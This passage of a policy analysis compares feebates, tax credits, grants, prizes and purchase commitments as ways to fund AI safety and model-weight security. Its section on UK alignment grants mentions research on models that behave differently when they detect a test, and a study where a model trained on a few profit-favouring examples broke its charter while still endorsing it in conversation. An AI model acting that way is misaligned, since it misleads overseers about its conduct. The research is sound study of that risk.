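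The working-paper version by D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin (2011) explains why. The rebates made many cars cheaper, so people bought more of them. Building and driving the extra cars emitted more carbon dioxide than the switch to cleaner models saved. Later modelling of French car sales finds that the feebate reduced average carbon emissions but increased local air pollution. Both results can be true, because average emissions can fall while the number of cars rises.

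The scheme did not always pay for itself either. In 2022 it raised €548 million and paid out €1.13 billion, according to IPP (2026). Some of the payments went to people who would have bought an electric car anyway, according to IPP's *The eco bonus-malus scheme*.

France made a polluting product cheaper for too many buyers. A government could make the same mistake with AI by paying rebates to developers whose models are safer than average but still dangerous. A feebate whose fees cover its rebates doesn't subsidize the industry as a whole, but it still lowers those developers' cost of supplying their models.

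### A feebate for two AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an AI feebate. The closest design is Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to use penalties on unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax the data used to train AI to slow progress towards human-level systems, and could also fund safety research. Neither would return the money to developers according to how safe they are, so the example below is only an illustration.

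Suppose two developers sell the same amount of AI services. An independent body gives developer A a risk score of 30 and developer B a score of 10, and each pays $5 million per point. The government divides the revenue equally between them because their output is equal.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 30 | 10 |
| Fee | $150 million | $50 million |
| Refund | $100 million | $100 million |
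| Net result | −$50 million | +$50 million |

If A cuts its score by one point, it saves $5 million in fees. But the shared pool also shrinks by $5 million, so A's refund falls by $2.5 million. A gains only $2.5 million overall, so it will turn down a safeguard that costs $3 million and removes one point, even though the government charges $5 million per point.

### Too few developers to share the pool

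Sterner and Höglund give the general formula. If *t* is the fee and *s* is a company's share of total output, reducing risk by one unit is worth

*t*(1 − *s*)

to the company. The Swedish scheme has so many plants that this hardly matters. No single owner has ever accounted for more than 12 percent of the energy in a year, so even the largest kept at least 88 percent of the incentive. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, say that a refunded charge works essentially like a tax "as long as there are many producers."

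The table shows the incentive in the AI example for different numbers of equally large developers.

| Developers | Gain from cutting one's own score by a point | Loss from helping every rival cut a point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 5 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 20 | $4.75 million | $4.75 million |

With five equal developers, the loss of incentive is tolerable, and the government could make up for it by raising the fee to $6.25 million. The loss is more serious if one developer dominates the market. A developer with 60 percent of output would gain only $2 million per point, and its models might be the most important to make safe.

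The last column shows a bigger problem, because a higher fee makes it worse. Suppose B discovers a training method that takes one point off any model's score. If B shares it with A, the pool shrinks and B's refund falls by $2.5 million, which cancels what B gained from using the method. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner identify the same weakness in the Swedish charge, especially for practical know-how that a company can't patent and sell. A feebate would pay AI developers to keep their best methods secret, even though much of the case for subsidizing AI safety rests on rivals adopting each other's methods.

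The developers could also agree not to improve. If both cut their scores by a point, each saves $5 million in fees and loses $5 million in refunds. Each gains only by being safer than the other, so neither has any financial reason to improve if it trusts its rival not to. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner warn that the incentive disappears when the companies in a scheme act together, which is much easier for five developers than for the operators of 400 boilers.

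One remedy is to divide each developer's fee among its rivals only. With two developers, A's $150 million fee would go to B, and B's $50 million fee would go to A. Each would then gain the full $5 million from cutting its own score by a point, but would lose the same amount by helping its rival do so.

Spending the revenue outside the industry, for example on independent safety research, would solve both problems. A developer would keep the full $5 million for each point it removed and lose no refund when a rival improved. The disadvantage is political, because Developer B gains $50 million a year from the feebate and might lobby for it, but would lose $50 million under a charge without refunds. A government could compromise by refunding half of the revenue. B would then break even, and with two equal developers, each would keep three quarters of the incentive.

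### Would a refund by output reward scale?

Sweden charges plants for their total emissions, so doubling a boiler's energy output usually about doubles the fee. An AI risk score might not reflect how much people use a model. In that case, a developer could double its output, pay the same fee and collect a larger refund. The table shows the effect when one developer doubles its output and the other does not change its own.

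| | Net result before | After doubling, if the fee depends on the model's score | After doubling, if the fee rises with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (score 30) | −$50 million | −$17 million | −$67 million |
| Developer B (score 10) | +$50 million | +$83 million | +$67 million |

If the fee depends only on the model's score, even the more dangerous developer gains $33 million by expanding. If the fee also rises with use, as in Sweden, only the safer developer gains by expanding. A fee that rises with use would suit risks such as fraud, which grow as more people use a model, but it would be less suited to the theft of model weights, because a stolen model can be dangerous even if it had few customers.

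The government would also need a common unit of output. Sweden could use energy, because a megawatt-hour from a paper mill is much like one from a power station, but AI has no such unit. If refunds were based on tokens, developers could collect more by making their models' answers longer. Refunds based on revenue would favour expensive products, and refunds based on computing power would directly reward companies for building larger models.

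### Refunds for spending or for verified safeguards

A refund based on spending avoids the need to measure output, but it again rewards developers for relabelling other work as safety spending. Suppose developers A and B each spend $200 million on safeguards and get $100 million from a $200 million pool. If A relabels $20 million of product work as safety spending, its share rises to 52 percent and its refund to about $105 million. That increase comes out of B's refund, so B has a reason to report A's false claims, but also to make false claims itself. If both relabel the same amount, neither gains. Relabelling can't raise the government's cost, whereas under a tax credit it could.

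The fixed pool also weakens the incentive to spend on real safeguards. If A spends an extra $20 million on them, it again gets back only about $5 million more, or 24 cents per dollar, although the average refund is 50 cents per dollar.

A refund for verified safeguards would be closer to Norway's support for particular pieces of equipment. An inspector might confirm that a developer stores its weights on isolated hardware, or that outside testers can't easily get past its filters against biological misuse. A developer would have no reason to exaggerate its costs if the payment were a fixed sum for each safeguard. But nobody knows how much a filter reduces the risk of a catastrophe, whereas a catalytic converter reduces pollution by a fairly predictable amount. A developer can also weaken a filter the day after an inspection, so the inspector would have to keep checking.

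| Refund depends on | What the government must measure | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A comparable unit of AI services | Low risk for each unit sold | May reward scale |
| Safeguard spending | The cost of eligible work | Buying more safeguards | Relabelling and inflated costs |
| Verified safeguards | Whether each safeguard is in place and working | Adopting measures on an approved list | The list may omit important risks |

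All three also need a way to set the fee, and it is doubtful that anyone can score AI risk precisely enough to charge $5 million a point. Sweden's rule for unmeasured boilers suggests a simpler method. The government could give every frontier developer the same high default score and deduct a fixed number of points for each safeguard the developer proves is working. If the default were 30 points and secure storage of model weights took off eight, a developer that proved it stored its weights securely would pay $40 million less. The deductions would still be rough judgements, but developers would have to produce the evidence, and any that refused inspection would pay the full fee.

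Of the three designs, verified safeguards combined with a default score seem the most practical for AI. The government could start with a few protections that inspectors already know how to check. It should avoid refunding all the revenue to developers, because there are so few of them that a full refund would discourage them from sharing safety methods.

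## Maryland's cybersecurity credit and the cost of securing model weights

Developers already have a business reason to protect their model weights, so a government that wants them to spend more has to estimate how much of the benefit goes to other people. Economists have a standard model for this, and Maryland has tried a tax credit for buying cybersecurity.

### How much to spend on security

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the model in 2002. A company has a chance *v* of suffering a successful attack, which would cost it *L*. If it spends *z* on security, the chance falls to *S(z)*, and each further dollar lowers it by less than the last. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by a dollar:

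−*S′(z)* × *L* = 1

For the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, a company's best level of security spending is never more than about 37 percent of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. Researchers later found functions that break this limit, so it is only a rule of thumb.

The company in this model ignores what an attack costs anyone else. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that these losses can make it rational for companies to spend too little. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added them to the model. If an attack costs outsiders *E*, the best level of spending for society follows the same rule, with *L* + *E* in place of *L*.

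For a hypothetical example, take one of Gordon and Loeb's simplest functions, which has the same falling shape as Tsoy's accident costs:

*S(z)* = *v*/(1 + *αz*)

Suppose a developer that spends nothing on security has a 40 percent chance of having its model weights stolen, and the first $10 million of security spending halves this chance (*α* = 0.1 per million dollars). A theft would cost the developer $400 million and outsiders $1.2 billion.

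| | Developer's own choice | With a 25 percent credit | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $30 million | $36 million | $70 million |
| Chance of theft | 10% | 8.7% | 5% |
| Expected loss to the developer | $40 million | $35 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss to outsiders | $120 million | $104 million | $60 million |

The credit costs the government $9 million and reduces outsiders' expected loss by $16 million, so it is worth having, but it closes only a small part of the gap. Closing all of it would take a subsidy rate of *E*/(*L* + *E*), the share of the total loss that falls on outsiders, which is 75 percent in this example.

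### Maryland's credit for small firms

Since 2018, Maryland has given small businesses a tax credit for half of what they spend on cybersecurity products and services. The buyer must have fewer than 50 employees in the state and can claim up to $50,000 a year. The seller must be headquartered in Maryland and meet one of several other conditions, such as having annual revenue below $5 million or being owned by a veteran. Purchases from any one seller can earn up to $200,000 of credits a year, and the whole programme can award up to $4 million.

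Few businesses have used Maryland's credit. State analysts Hill, MacDonagh and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Credit for the Purchase of Cybersecurity Technology or Services*, counted 86 buyers and $2.1 million of credits by June 2023. Maryland has more than 100,000 firms of eligible size, so fewer than one in a thousand had claimed the credit. Over half of the buyers claimed it in only one year, and the average credit was between $10,000 and $14,000 in every full year. Purchases from one seller accounted for almost half of all credits.

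Hill and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low take-up. Many owners don't think they are at risk, some can't afford good protection even at half price, and others may never have heard of the credit. The credit also doesn't help businesses that owe no state income tax.

Some of the money probably paid for security that businesses would have bought anyway. According to the state's commerce department, customers who could no longer get the credit because their seller had reached its annual cap usually went ahead with the purchase. This evidence is not conclusive, because those customers had already signed contracts and may have done so expecting the credit.

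### Security or local industry

The 2018 law did not state a purpose for the credit. The commerce department described two, protecting small businesses and promoting Maryland's cybersecurity industry, but in its 2022 report it counted help to any Maryland business as a success. Nobody appears to have measured whether buyers suffered fewer breaches. According to the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Buy Maryland Cybersecurity Tax Credit (BMC)*, a buyer needs only an invoice and proof of payment, and does not have to report anything afterwards.

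The rule about in-state sellers can work against security. Suppose a national company sells a service for $6,000 and a Maryland company sells an equivalent one for $10,000. With the credit, the Maryland service costs the buyer $5,000, so the buyer switches. The state has spent $5,000 and total spending on the service has risen by $4,000, but the buyer is no safer. If the national company's service was better, the buyer is less safe than before.

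So the credit looks more like industrial policy than security policy, although the evidence that it helped the industry is also weak. Supporters had argued that sales would attract investors to young security companies, but Hill and colleagues questioned how much of the leading seller's success came from the credit. They advised the legislature to consider ending it and looking at alternatives such as grants.

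The commerce department instead asked for a bigger programme. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Income Tax* (2026) analyses a bill that would have made the credit refundable, opened it to larger buyers and raised the cap for each seller to $1 million. The bill's stated purpose was to promote the state's cybersecurity industry by helping Maryland businesses and non-profits buy from it. Awards had averaged a little over $400,000 a year, about a tenth of the $4 million limit, and the analysts assumed the changes would raise them to the full amount. The Senate passed the bill 41–0 in February 2026, but it died in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *MD SB25* (2026). The credit continues on its old terms, and some sellers have already reached their cap for 2026.

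### The federal review of 2013

The federal government had considered tax incentives for cybersecurity before Maryland did. In February 2013, President Obama issued Executive Order 13636, which called for voluntary security standards for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. He also directed three departments to recommend ways to encourage companies to adopt the standards. Six of the eight earlier sets of proposals that Homeland Security reviewed had recommended tax incentives.

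The Department of Homeland Security's *Incentives Study Analytic Report* (2013) put tax incentives in its second tier, below grants and, for regulated utilities, permission to recover security costs through customers' bills. One reason was that a company can receive a grant before it spends the money, while a tax credit comes afterwards, too late for a company that can't fund the work upfront. The department also worried that companies would choose security measures that weren't cost-effective, and that the government would overpay companies that already had good security. These ratings were qualitative judgements. The evidence on tax incentives came largely from studies of research credits, one of which reported benefits of 29 cents to $2 for each dollar of cost.

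The Department of Commerce's *Recommendations to the President on Incentives for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* went further and advised against any more study of tax incentives. Companies that responded to its consultation disagreed about whether such incentives would work and which kind was best. The department thought it would be hard to make the incentives large enough to change companies' behaviour without costing the government too much.

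In its *Summary Report to the President on Cybersecurity Incentives*, the Treasury Department said an incentive should match the size of the underinvestment, be cost-effective, adapt to new information, avoid duplicating other incentives and lead companies to spend their own money. It assessed seven policies and thought five deserved further consideration. A credit like Maryland's would match the size of the underinvestment poorly, because it pays the same 50 percent whether a breach would harm only the buyer or thousands of its customers.

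The law firm Hunton's *Obama Administration Releases Incentive Reports on Cybersecurity* (2013) says the three reports together identified eight kinds of incentive, none of which was tax relief. But MeriTalk reports that in March 2024 a federal advisory committee on telecommunications called for tax deductions or grants to close the gap between what companies spend on security and what national security requires.

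### Five levels of security for model weights

For AI developers, that gap depends on who might try to steal the weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. Each level describes the strongest attacker a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
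| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups, or the developer's own staff |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer has to defend against all the serious ones, because a thief needs only one that works.

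The highest level, level 5, involves buildings and hardware as well as software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed from the start to run trained models at this level. Engineers would divide the computers into separate zones, link the zones with devices that let data travel in only one direction, and mathematically verify the rules for communication between them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to set detailed requirements for the level, warns that the attackers' expertise may be years ahead of anything publicly known.

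Even a perfectly secure data centre wouldn't protect everything of value. Another RAND report extends the five levels to the techniques developers use to build their models. These are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and employees' heads. A state that fails to steal a model might still learn enough of these techniques to train its own.

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers don't disclose this and that some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Reliable public figures for the cost of level 5 are also hard to find. A legislature setting a subsidy today would therefore not know developers' current levels or how much it would cost to raise them.

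### Which security the public should pay for

Developers would buy basic security even without a tax credit, because they need passwords, access controls and protection for customer data to stay in business, and a large customer may demand them before signing a contract. A credit for this work would mostly be a windfall, as part of Maryland's probably was.

Protection against organised criminals benefits both the developer and outsiders. A gang that stole a model might sell it or demand a ransom, so the developer would lose money and reputation. Outsiders would suffer too if the buyers used the model for fraud or cyberattacks. If each side bore half the total loss, the formula would give a subsidy rate of 50 percent.

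A theft by a state could cost the developer much less. The state might keep the model secret and use it for espionage or weapons research, and the developer might never lose a customer or even learn of the theft. If the developer would bear $100 million of a $2 billion loss, the formula gives a credit rate of 95 percent. At that rate, a developer that spent $10 million on unnecessary equipment would pay only $500,000 of it, so the government would have to control costs itself, in effect running a security programme through the tax system.

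In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. Developers might then need some of the higher protections meant for states to stop ordinary criminals as well, which would give them more reason of their own to pay for those protections.

### Credit, mandate, assistance or procurement

A developer defending a model against a state may have to spend a great deal before its security improves at all. If the model is held in two buildings and the developer secures only one, for example, the thief can go to the other. A small subsidy might therefore achieve nothing. Gordon and Loeb's assumption that every dollar spent on security helps a little, and that the first dollars help most, describes this kind of defence poorly.

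Suppose that a secure facility costs $500 million and cuts the chance that a state steals a model from 60 to 10 percent, and that a theft would cost the developer $100 million and outsiders $1.9 billion. The facility is then worth $50 million to the developer and $950 million to outsiders. It is worth building, but the developer won't build it unless somebody else covers $450 million of the cost.

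| Policy | Would the developer build it? | Who would pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent credit | No | Nobody |
| Credit slightly above 90 percent | Yes | Mostly taxpayers |
| Mandate | Yes, or it would give up the model | The developer |
| Direct assistance worth more than $450 million | Yes | Mostly taxpayers |
| Condition for selling to the government | Only if the contracts bring more than $450 million in profit | The developer, or taxpayers through higher prices |

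A credit based on the research credit would work even less well than the table suggests, because it would not cover equipment the developer owns.

A mandate applies to every developer, whatever its tax position, which is an advantage the table doesn't show. If three developers have equally powerful models and each has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is about 14 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. If one developer can't use a credit because it owes no tax, and its chance of theft stays at 40 percent, the combined chance rises to 46 percent. Thieves who failed elsewhere would probably also turn to the weakest developer, raising the risk further. But a law that required level 5 before anyone knew how to reach it would in practice ban the most capable models.

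Direct assistance is the most promising policy for the top levels, partly because money may not be enough. If state attackers know things that the public doesn't, a developer can't rely on hiring a company to stop them. Intelligence agencies may have the necessary knowledge and could share warnings, test defences or help to vet staff. Nevo calls for a national effort to reach level 5. The government would still need to avoid paying for security that developers would have bought anyway, for example by requiring them to reach level 3 at their own expense first.

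A procurement condition is easier to introduce because the government can set requirements for its suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security noted in 2013 that procurement incentives affect only companies that sell to the government. A developer could also satisfy the condition by securing only the copy of the model that the government uses, so the contract would have to cover every copy of the weights.

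## Grants, prizes and purchase promises: British alignment grants and the pneumococcal vaccine

A tax credit pays for whatever eligible work companies choose to do. A government can instead choose research projects and fund them as they go, which economists call push funding. It can also promise to pay for a result only once it exists, which is called pull funding. Britain has used push funding for AI alignment since 2025. The best-known pull scheme is a promise that donors made in 2007 to buy pneumococcal vaccine for children in poor countries.

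### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, or roughly $36 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists other backers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funds, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The published figures don't show how much of the money comes from taxpayers.

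The fund is small compared with frontier developers' budgets but large for independent alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, a major private funder, gave about $12 million for technical alignment work the year before.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, so about one in 13 succeeded. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award was about £450,000.

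The awards cover a wide range of fields. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A project at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) will examine models that behave differently when they detect a test, and the institute promises to release the project's tools as open source.

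Applicants can't count on another round. The government said in February that a new round would open in the summer, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although further academic grants would follow. A research group can't hire people for several years when funding is this uncertain. ARI's tax credit would at least have a known expiry date, ten years away.

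Other government grants are smaller. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project, and an earlier scheme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public services from AI failures. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) reports that an American university consortium backed by $20 million of federal money awarded just over $515,000 to five projects in August 2026. These include research on public trust and a course in responsible AI for public-health students, which are only distantly related to preventing a catastrophe.

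### How the British fund chooses projects

UK AISI's *How to apply* describes two stages. Applicants first submit a short proposal, and UK AISI judges whether it is relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it. In the first round, 101 proposals passed this stage. The team behind each one then spent about four weeks improving its plan with a specialist, and a panel that did not include that specialist assessed the final version.

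Like expert pre-approval for a tax credit, this process limits relabelling but doesn't ensure that the funded research is additional. The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but the Alignment Project has no such criterion. A strong team with a good proposal could also have raised money elsewhere.

Some of the funders are AI developers, which creates a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence selection and only pays for more projects that experts had already vetted. But the first round's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a developer could steer its contribution away from research that might embarrass it, although there is no sign that any has.

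UK AISI pays the teams it funds monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. It can stop paying a team that does no work, but it still bears the risk that competent work produces no useful results. A small charity may struggle to pay salaries for a month before the grant arrives, and UK AISI pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world can apply. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects should generally last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if UK AISI funds them directly. These limits suit experiments better than five-year research programmes.

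### An early result

It is too soon to judge the Alignment Project by its results, but one paper it helped to fund is an example of the research its grants support. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that several research groups have proposed for making models behave well in situations their training didn't cover. In this method, developers train a model on millions of words describing the principles it should follow before it learns to act as an assistant.

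Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for the job. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before.

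The method also taught rules poorly when the worked examples left them out. The largest model followed two such rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model trained without any text about the charter. Baines and colleagues warn that the methods developers use in private may differ from theirs.

A developer has little to gain by publishing a result like this, because it doesn't improve a product and it casts doubt on a method the developer may use itself. The result could still save other developers from relying on a weak safeguard, so it fits the original case for a subsidy well. But one paper isn't enough to judge whether 60 grants were worth £27 million, or whether Baines and colleagues would have found the money elsewhere.

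### What small research grants cause

Better evidence on additionality comes from American energy start-ups. The Small Business Innovation Research programme gives small firms grants in two phases. At the US Department of Energy, the first was about $150,000 and the second up to $1 million. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those at the top. The economist Sabrina Howell obtained the rankings for 1995 to 2013 from two of the department's offices, including those of the losing applicants (Howell, report for the Department of Energy, 2019).

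Howell compared firms just above the funding cutoff with firms just below it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used the same method, regression discontinuity, to study British tax relief. The National Academies consider Howell's study notable because earlier researchers could not observe rejected applicants.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) finds that a first-phase grant raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. At $150,000 per grant, the government spent about $1.7 million for each additional firm that raised venture capital. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also finds large increases in patents and revenue, especially among firms that were short of money. The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes. Howell considers it unlikely that they helped simply by showing investors that experts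 approved of the firm.

The larger second-phase grants did much less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that their only measurable effect was a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40 percent of first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, and many of these had already found investors. The second-phase grants therefore went disproportionately to firms that investors had passed over.

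These results favour many small grants over a few large ones, at least for companies that build evaluation tools or secure hardware. They are less informative about alignment theory at universities. A company can use a prototype to persuade an investor to take over the funding, but theoretical work has no investors to take over, so the government may have to keep paying.

UK AISI could run a rough version of Howell's test on its own fund. It rejected 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals and could check in a few years how many of the 41 went ahead anyway. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but if 30 went ahead, the grants probably changed little.

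### The promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 it was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries, according to NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*. Companies had little reason to make vaccines for these countries, which could not pay much.

They also faced what economists call a hold-up problem. A company has to build a factory before it can negotiate a price. After that, the company is better off selling at any price above the cost of making another dose than not selling, so a buyer can push the price too low for the company to recover its investment. A company that expects this won't build the factory. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows formally how a binding promise made in advance can solve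 the problem.

Five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines. The money paid suppliers a top-up on their early sales rather than buying a fixed number of doses. In return, suppliers accepted a price cap, known as the tail price, of $3.50 per dose for the rest of a ten-year contract. The top-up added $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so suppliers received $7 for each of those.

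Each supplier's share of the fund depended on how much vaccine it agreed to supply, measured against a target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. That was 15 percent of the target, so each company could earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, in top-ups. Over ten years, a company that sold all 300 million doses at the maximum price would receive

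300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1.275 billion

or $4.25 per dose on average. The buyers guaranteed only a small part of these sales in advance, so suppliers still carried the risk that countries would not want the vaccine.

To qualify, a vaccine had to cover the strains that cause at least 60 percent of serious pneumococcal infections in the target region, including three named strains. It had to be suitable for infants, and the World Health Organization had to approve its safety and quality. The donors could write these requirements because researchers already knew how to test a pneumococcal vaccine.

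### Did the promise save lives or overpay?

Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that by 2020 suppliers had developed three pneumococcal vaccines and countries had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. By 2018 the vaccine reached nearly half the infants in the countries supported by Gavi, the international vaccine fund.

The vaccine saved those lives, but the promise was responsible for only some of them. When the donors made the promise, a vaccine against seven strains had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and versions covering more of the strains common in poor countries were at a late stage of development. The companies would have finished these anyway for their richer customers, but the promise could change how soon they built enough capacity to supply poor countries too.

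The pneumococcal vaccine is usually compared with the rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought the rotavirus vaccine over much the same period without a purchase promise. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average about five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. This suggests that the promise helped, but the vaccines also differed in other ways, including their supply problems, and comparing two products can't separate the causes. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed reviews, described checking the robustness of Kremer and colleagues' estimates as an obvious next step.

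Critics such as the sociologist Donald Light argued that the donors paid too much to companies that had already developed their vaccines. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, campaigned for a price of $5 for all three doses a child needs, less than half the $10.50 that the cap allowed. For 150 million children, the difference is $825 million before any top-up.

The companies kept their costs secret, so it is unclear whether they would have built the factories for $5 per child. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, offered the vaccine for $2 a dose in 2020. That price suggests the cap was generous by then, but doesn't show what GSK and Pfizer would have accepted in 2010.

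The purchase promise could have been good value and still have cost more than necessary. If it saved only a tenth of the 700,000 lives, the $1.5 billion fund spent about $21,000 per life, far below the $10 million American regulators use as the value of a life. But any money donors overpaid could have bought other vaccines and saved more children.

Kremer and colleagues later used a model to explain why a purchase commitment needs a different design at each stage of a product's development. For a product that nearly exists, the main task is getting suppliers to build capacity, so contracts should tie the money to quantities, as the pneumococcal contracts did. For a distant product, the reward has to cover the cost of research that may fail. The pneumococcal scheme is therefore decent evidence about getting a known product to more people, but weak evidence that a purchase promise can cause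 an invention. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, reviewed the scheme together with America's purchases of COVID-19 vaccine and concluded that such commitments are promising but need to be combined with other measures.

### A prize that paid for small findings

A prize also rewards results, but it usually pays once, and the winner doesn't have to supply anything afterwards. Priority review vouchers are prizes of this kind that give drug developers faster regulatory review instead of cash.

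In 2022 a group of AI researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, for examples of tasks at which language models get worse as they get larger. Models usually improve with size, and the organisers thought the exceptions might reveal dangers that would grow as models became more powerful. Entrants submitted sets of test questions, which the organisers ran on models of different sizes.

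The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 and no grand or second prizes, because they judged that no entry met the higher standard. They spent $55,000, about a fifth of the pool. Researchers at Google then tested a model trained with five times as much computing power on the 11 winning tasks. As models grew, performance got steadily worse on only four of the tasks. On six others it fell at first and then recovered.

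The contest protected its funders well, since they paid little for modest results. It also showed how quickly a measurable target can become outdated. The entries met the rule for the models available in 2022, but a larger model overturned most of the findings within months. A government prize for "a safeguard that no current attack defeats" could likewise reward one that a new attack soon defeats.

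Arbel's proposed presidential medal would avoid part of this problem, because judges could consider a developer's work broadly. But they would have no clear test for choosing the winner, so developers would be much less certain what they had to achieve.

### The four instruments compared

| | Tax credit | Grant | Prize | Purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work? | The company | The funder, from researchers' proposals | The organiser sets the goal and entrants choose the method | The buyer describes the product and suppliers choose how to make it |
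| Who bears the risk of failure? | Mostly the company, with taxpayers covering the credit's share | The funder | The entrants | The suppliers |
| When does the money arrive? | After the spending, once the company owes tax | During the work | After the judges accept a result | As customers buy each unit |
| What must the law or contract specify in advance? | Which spending counts | Topics and selection criteria | How to win | The product, the price and the maximum payment |
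| Who can receive it? | Companies | Companies, universities and charities | Usually anyone | Anyone who can supply the product in quantity |

A tax credit helps companies but not universities or charities that owe no tax. A company could pay a university to do the work and claim the credit on part of the fee, but the company would then choose the subject. This is a serious gap for alignment theory and interpretability, which universities are well suited to study.

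Grants fill that gap, but OpenAI points out that outsiders often lack the computing power and access to frontier models that some alignment research needs. The Alignment Project helps by offering computing credits, though only developers can give access to their models. A tax credit may therefore still be the more natural subsidy for work that has to happen inside a developer.

Prizes and purchase commitments favour organisations that already have money. A university group can't spend $5 million in the hope of winning it back three years later. A government could give several teams small grants to build a prototype, then promise to buy the version that works. The UK government took a similar approach when it launched the Alignment Project, inviting investors to offer start-ups venture funding alongside the research grants.

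### What a purchase promise for AI safety could buy

Pinsent (2024), in *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, describes advance market commitments as a way to create products that society needs but that lack a natural market. AI safety also lacks a natural market, but it is difficult to find a safety product that a contract can define.

Published proposals do not include a purchase promise. Arbel's section on "market guarantees" consists of procurement preferences and patent licensing, neither of which commits a buyer to a given quantity at a given price. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends developing specifications for the most demanding security tests and protocols for auditing AI companies. A buyer would need such documents before making a purchase promise. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells these services and,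 as the paper discloses, could gain from the recommendations.

Secure hardware, such as the one-way data device in RAND's design for protecting model weights, is the closest parallel to the vaccine. A specification could state how much data the device must carry, which properties engineers must prove mathematically, and how long it must withstand an attack by a government testing team. The buyers would be frontier developers and governments that run AI models on secret data. With so few buyers, a supplier would face the same hold-up problem as a vaccine maker.

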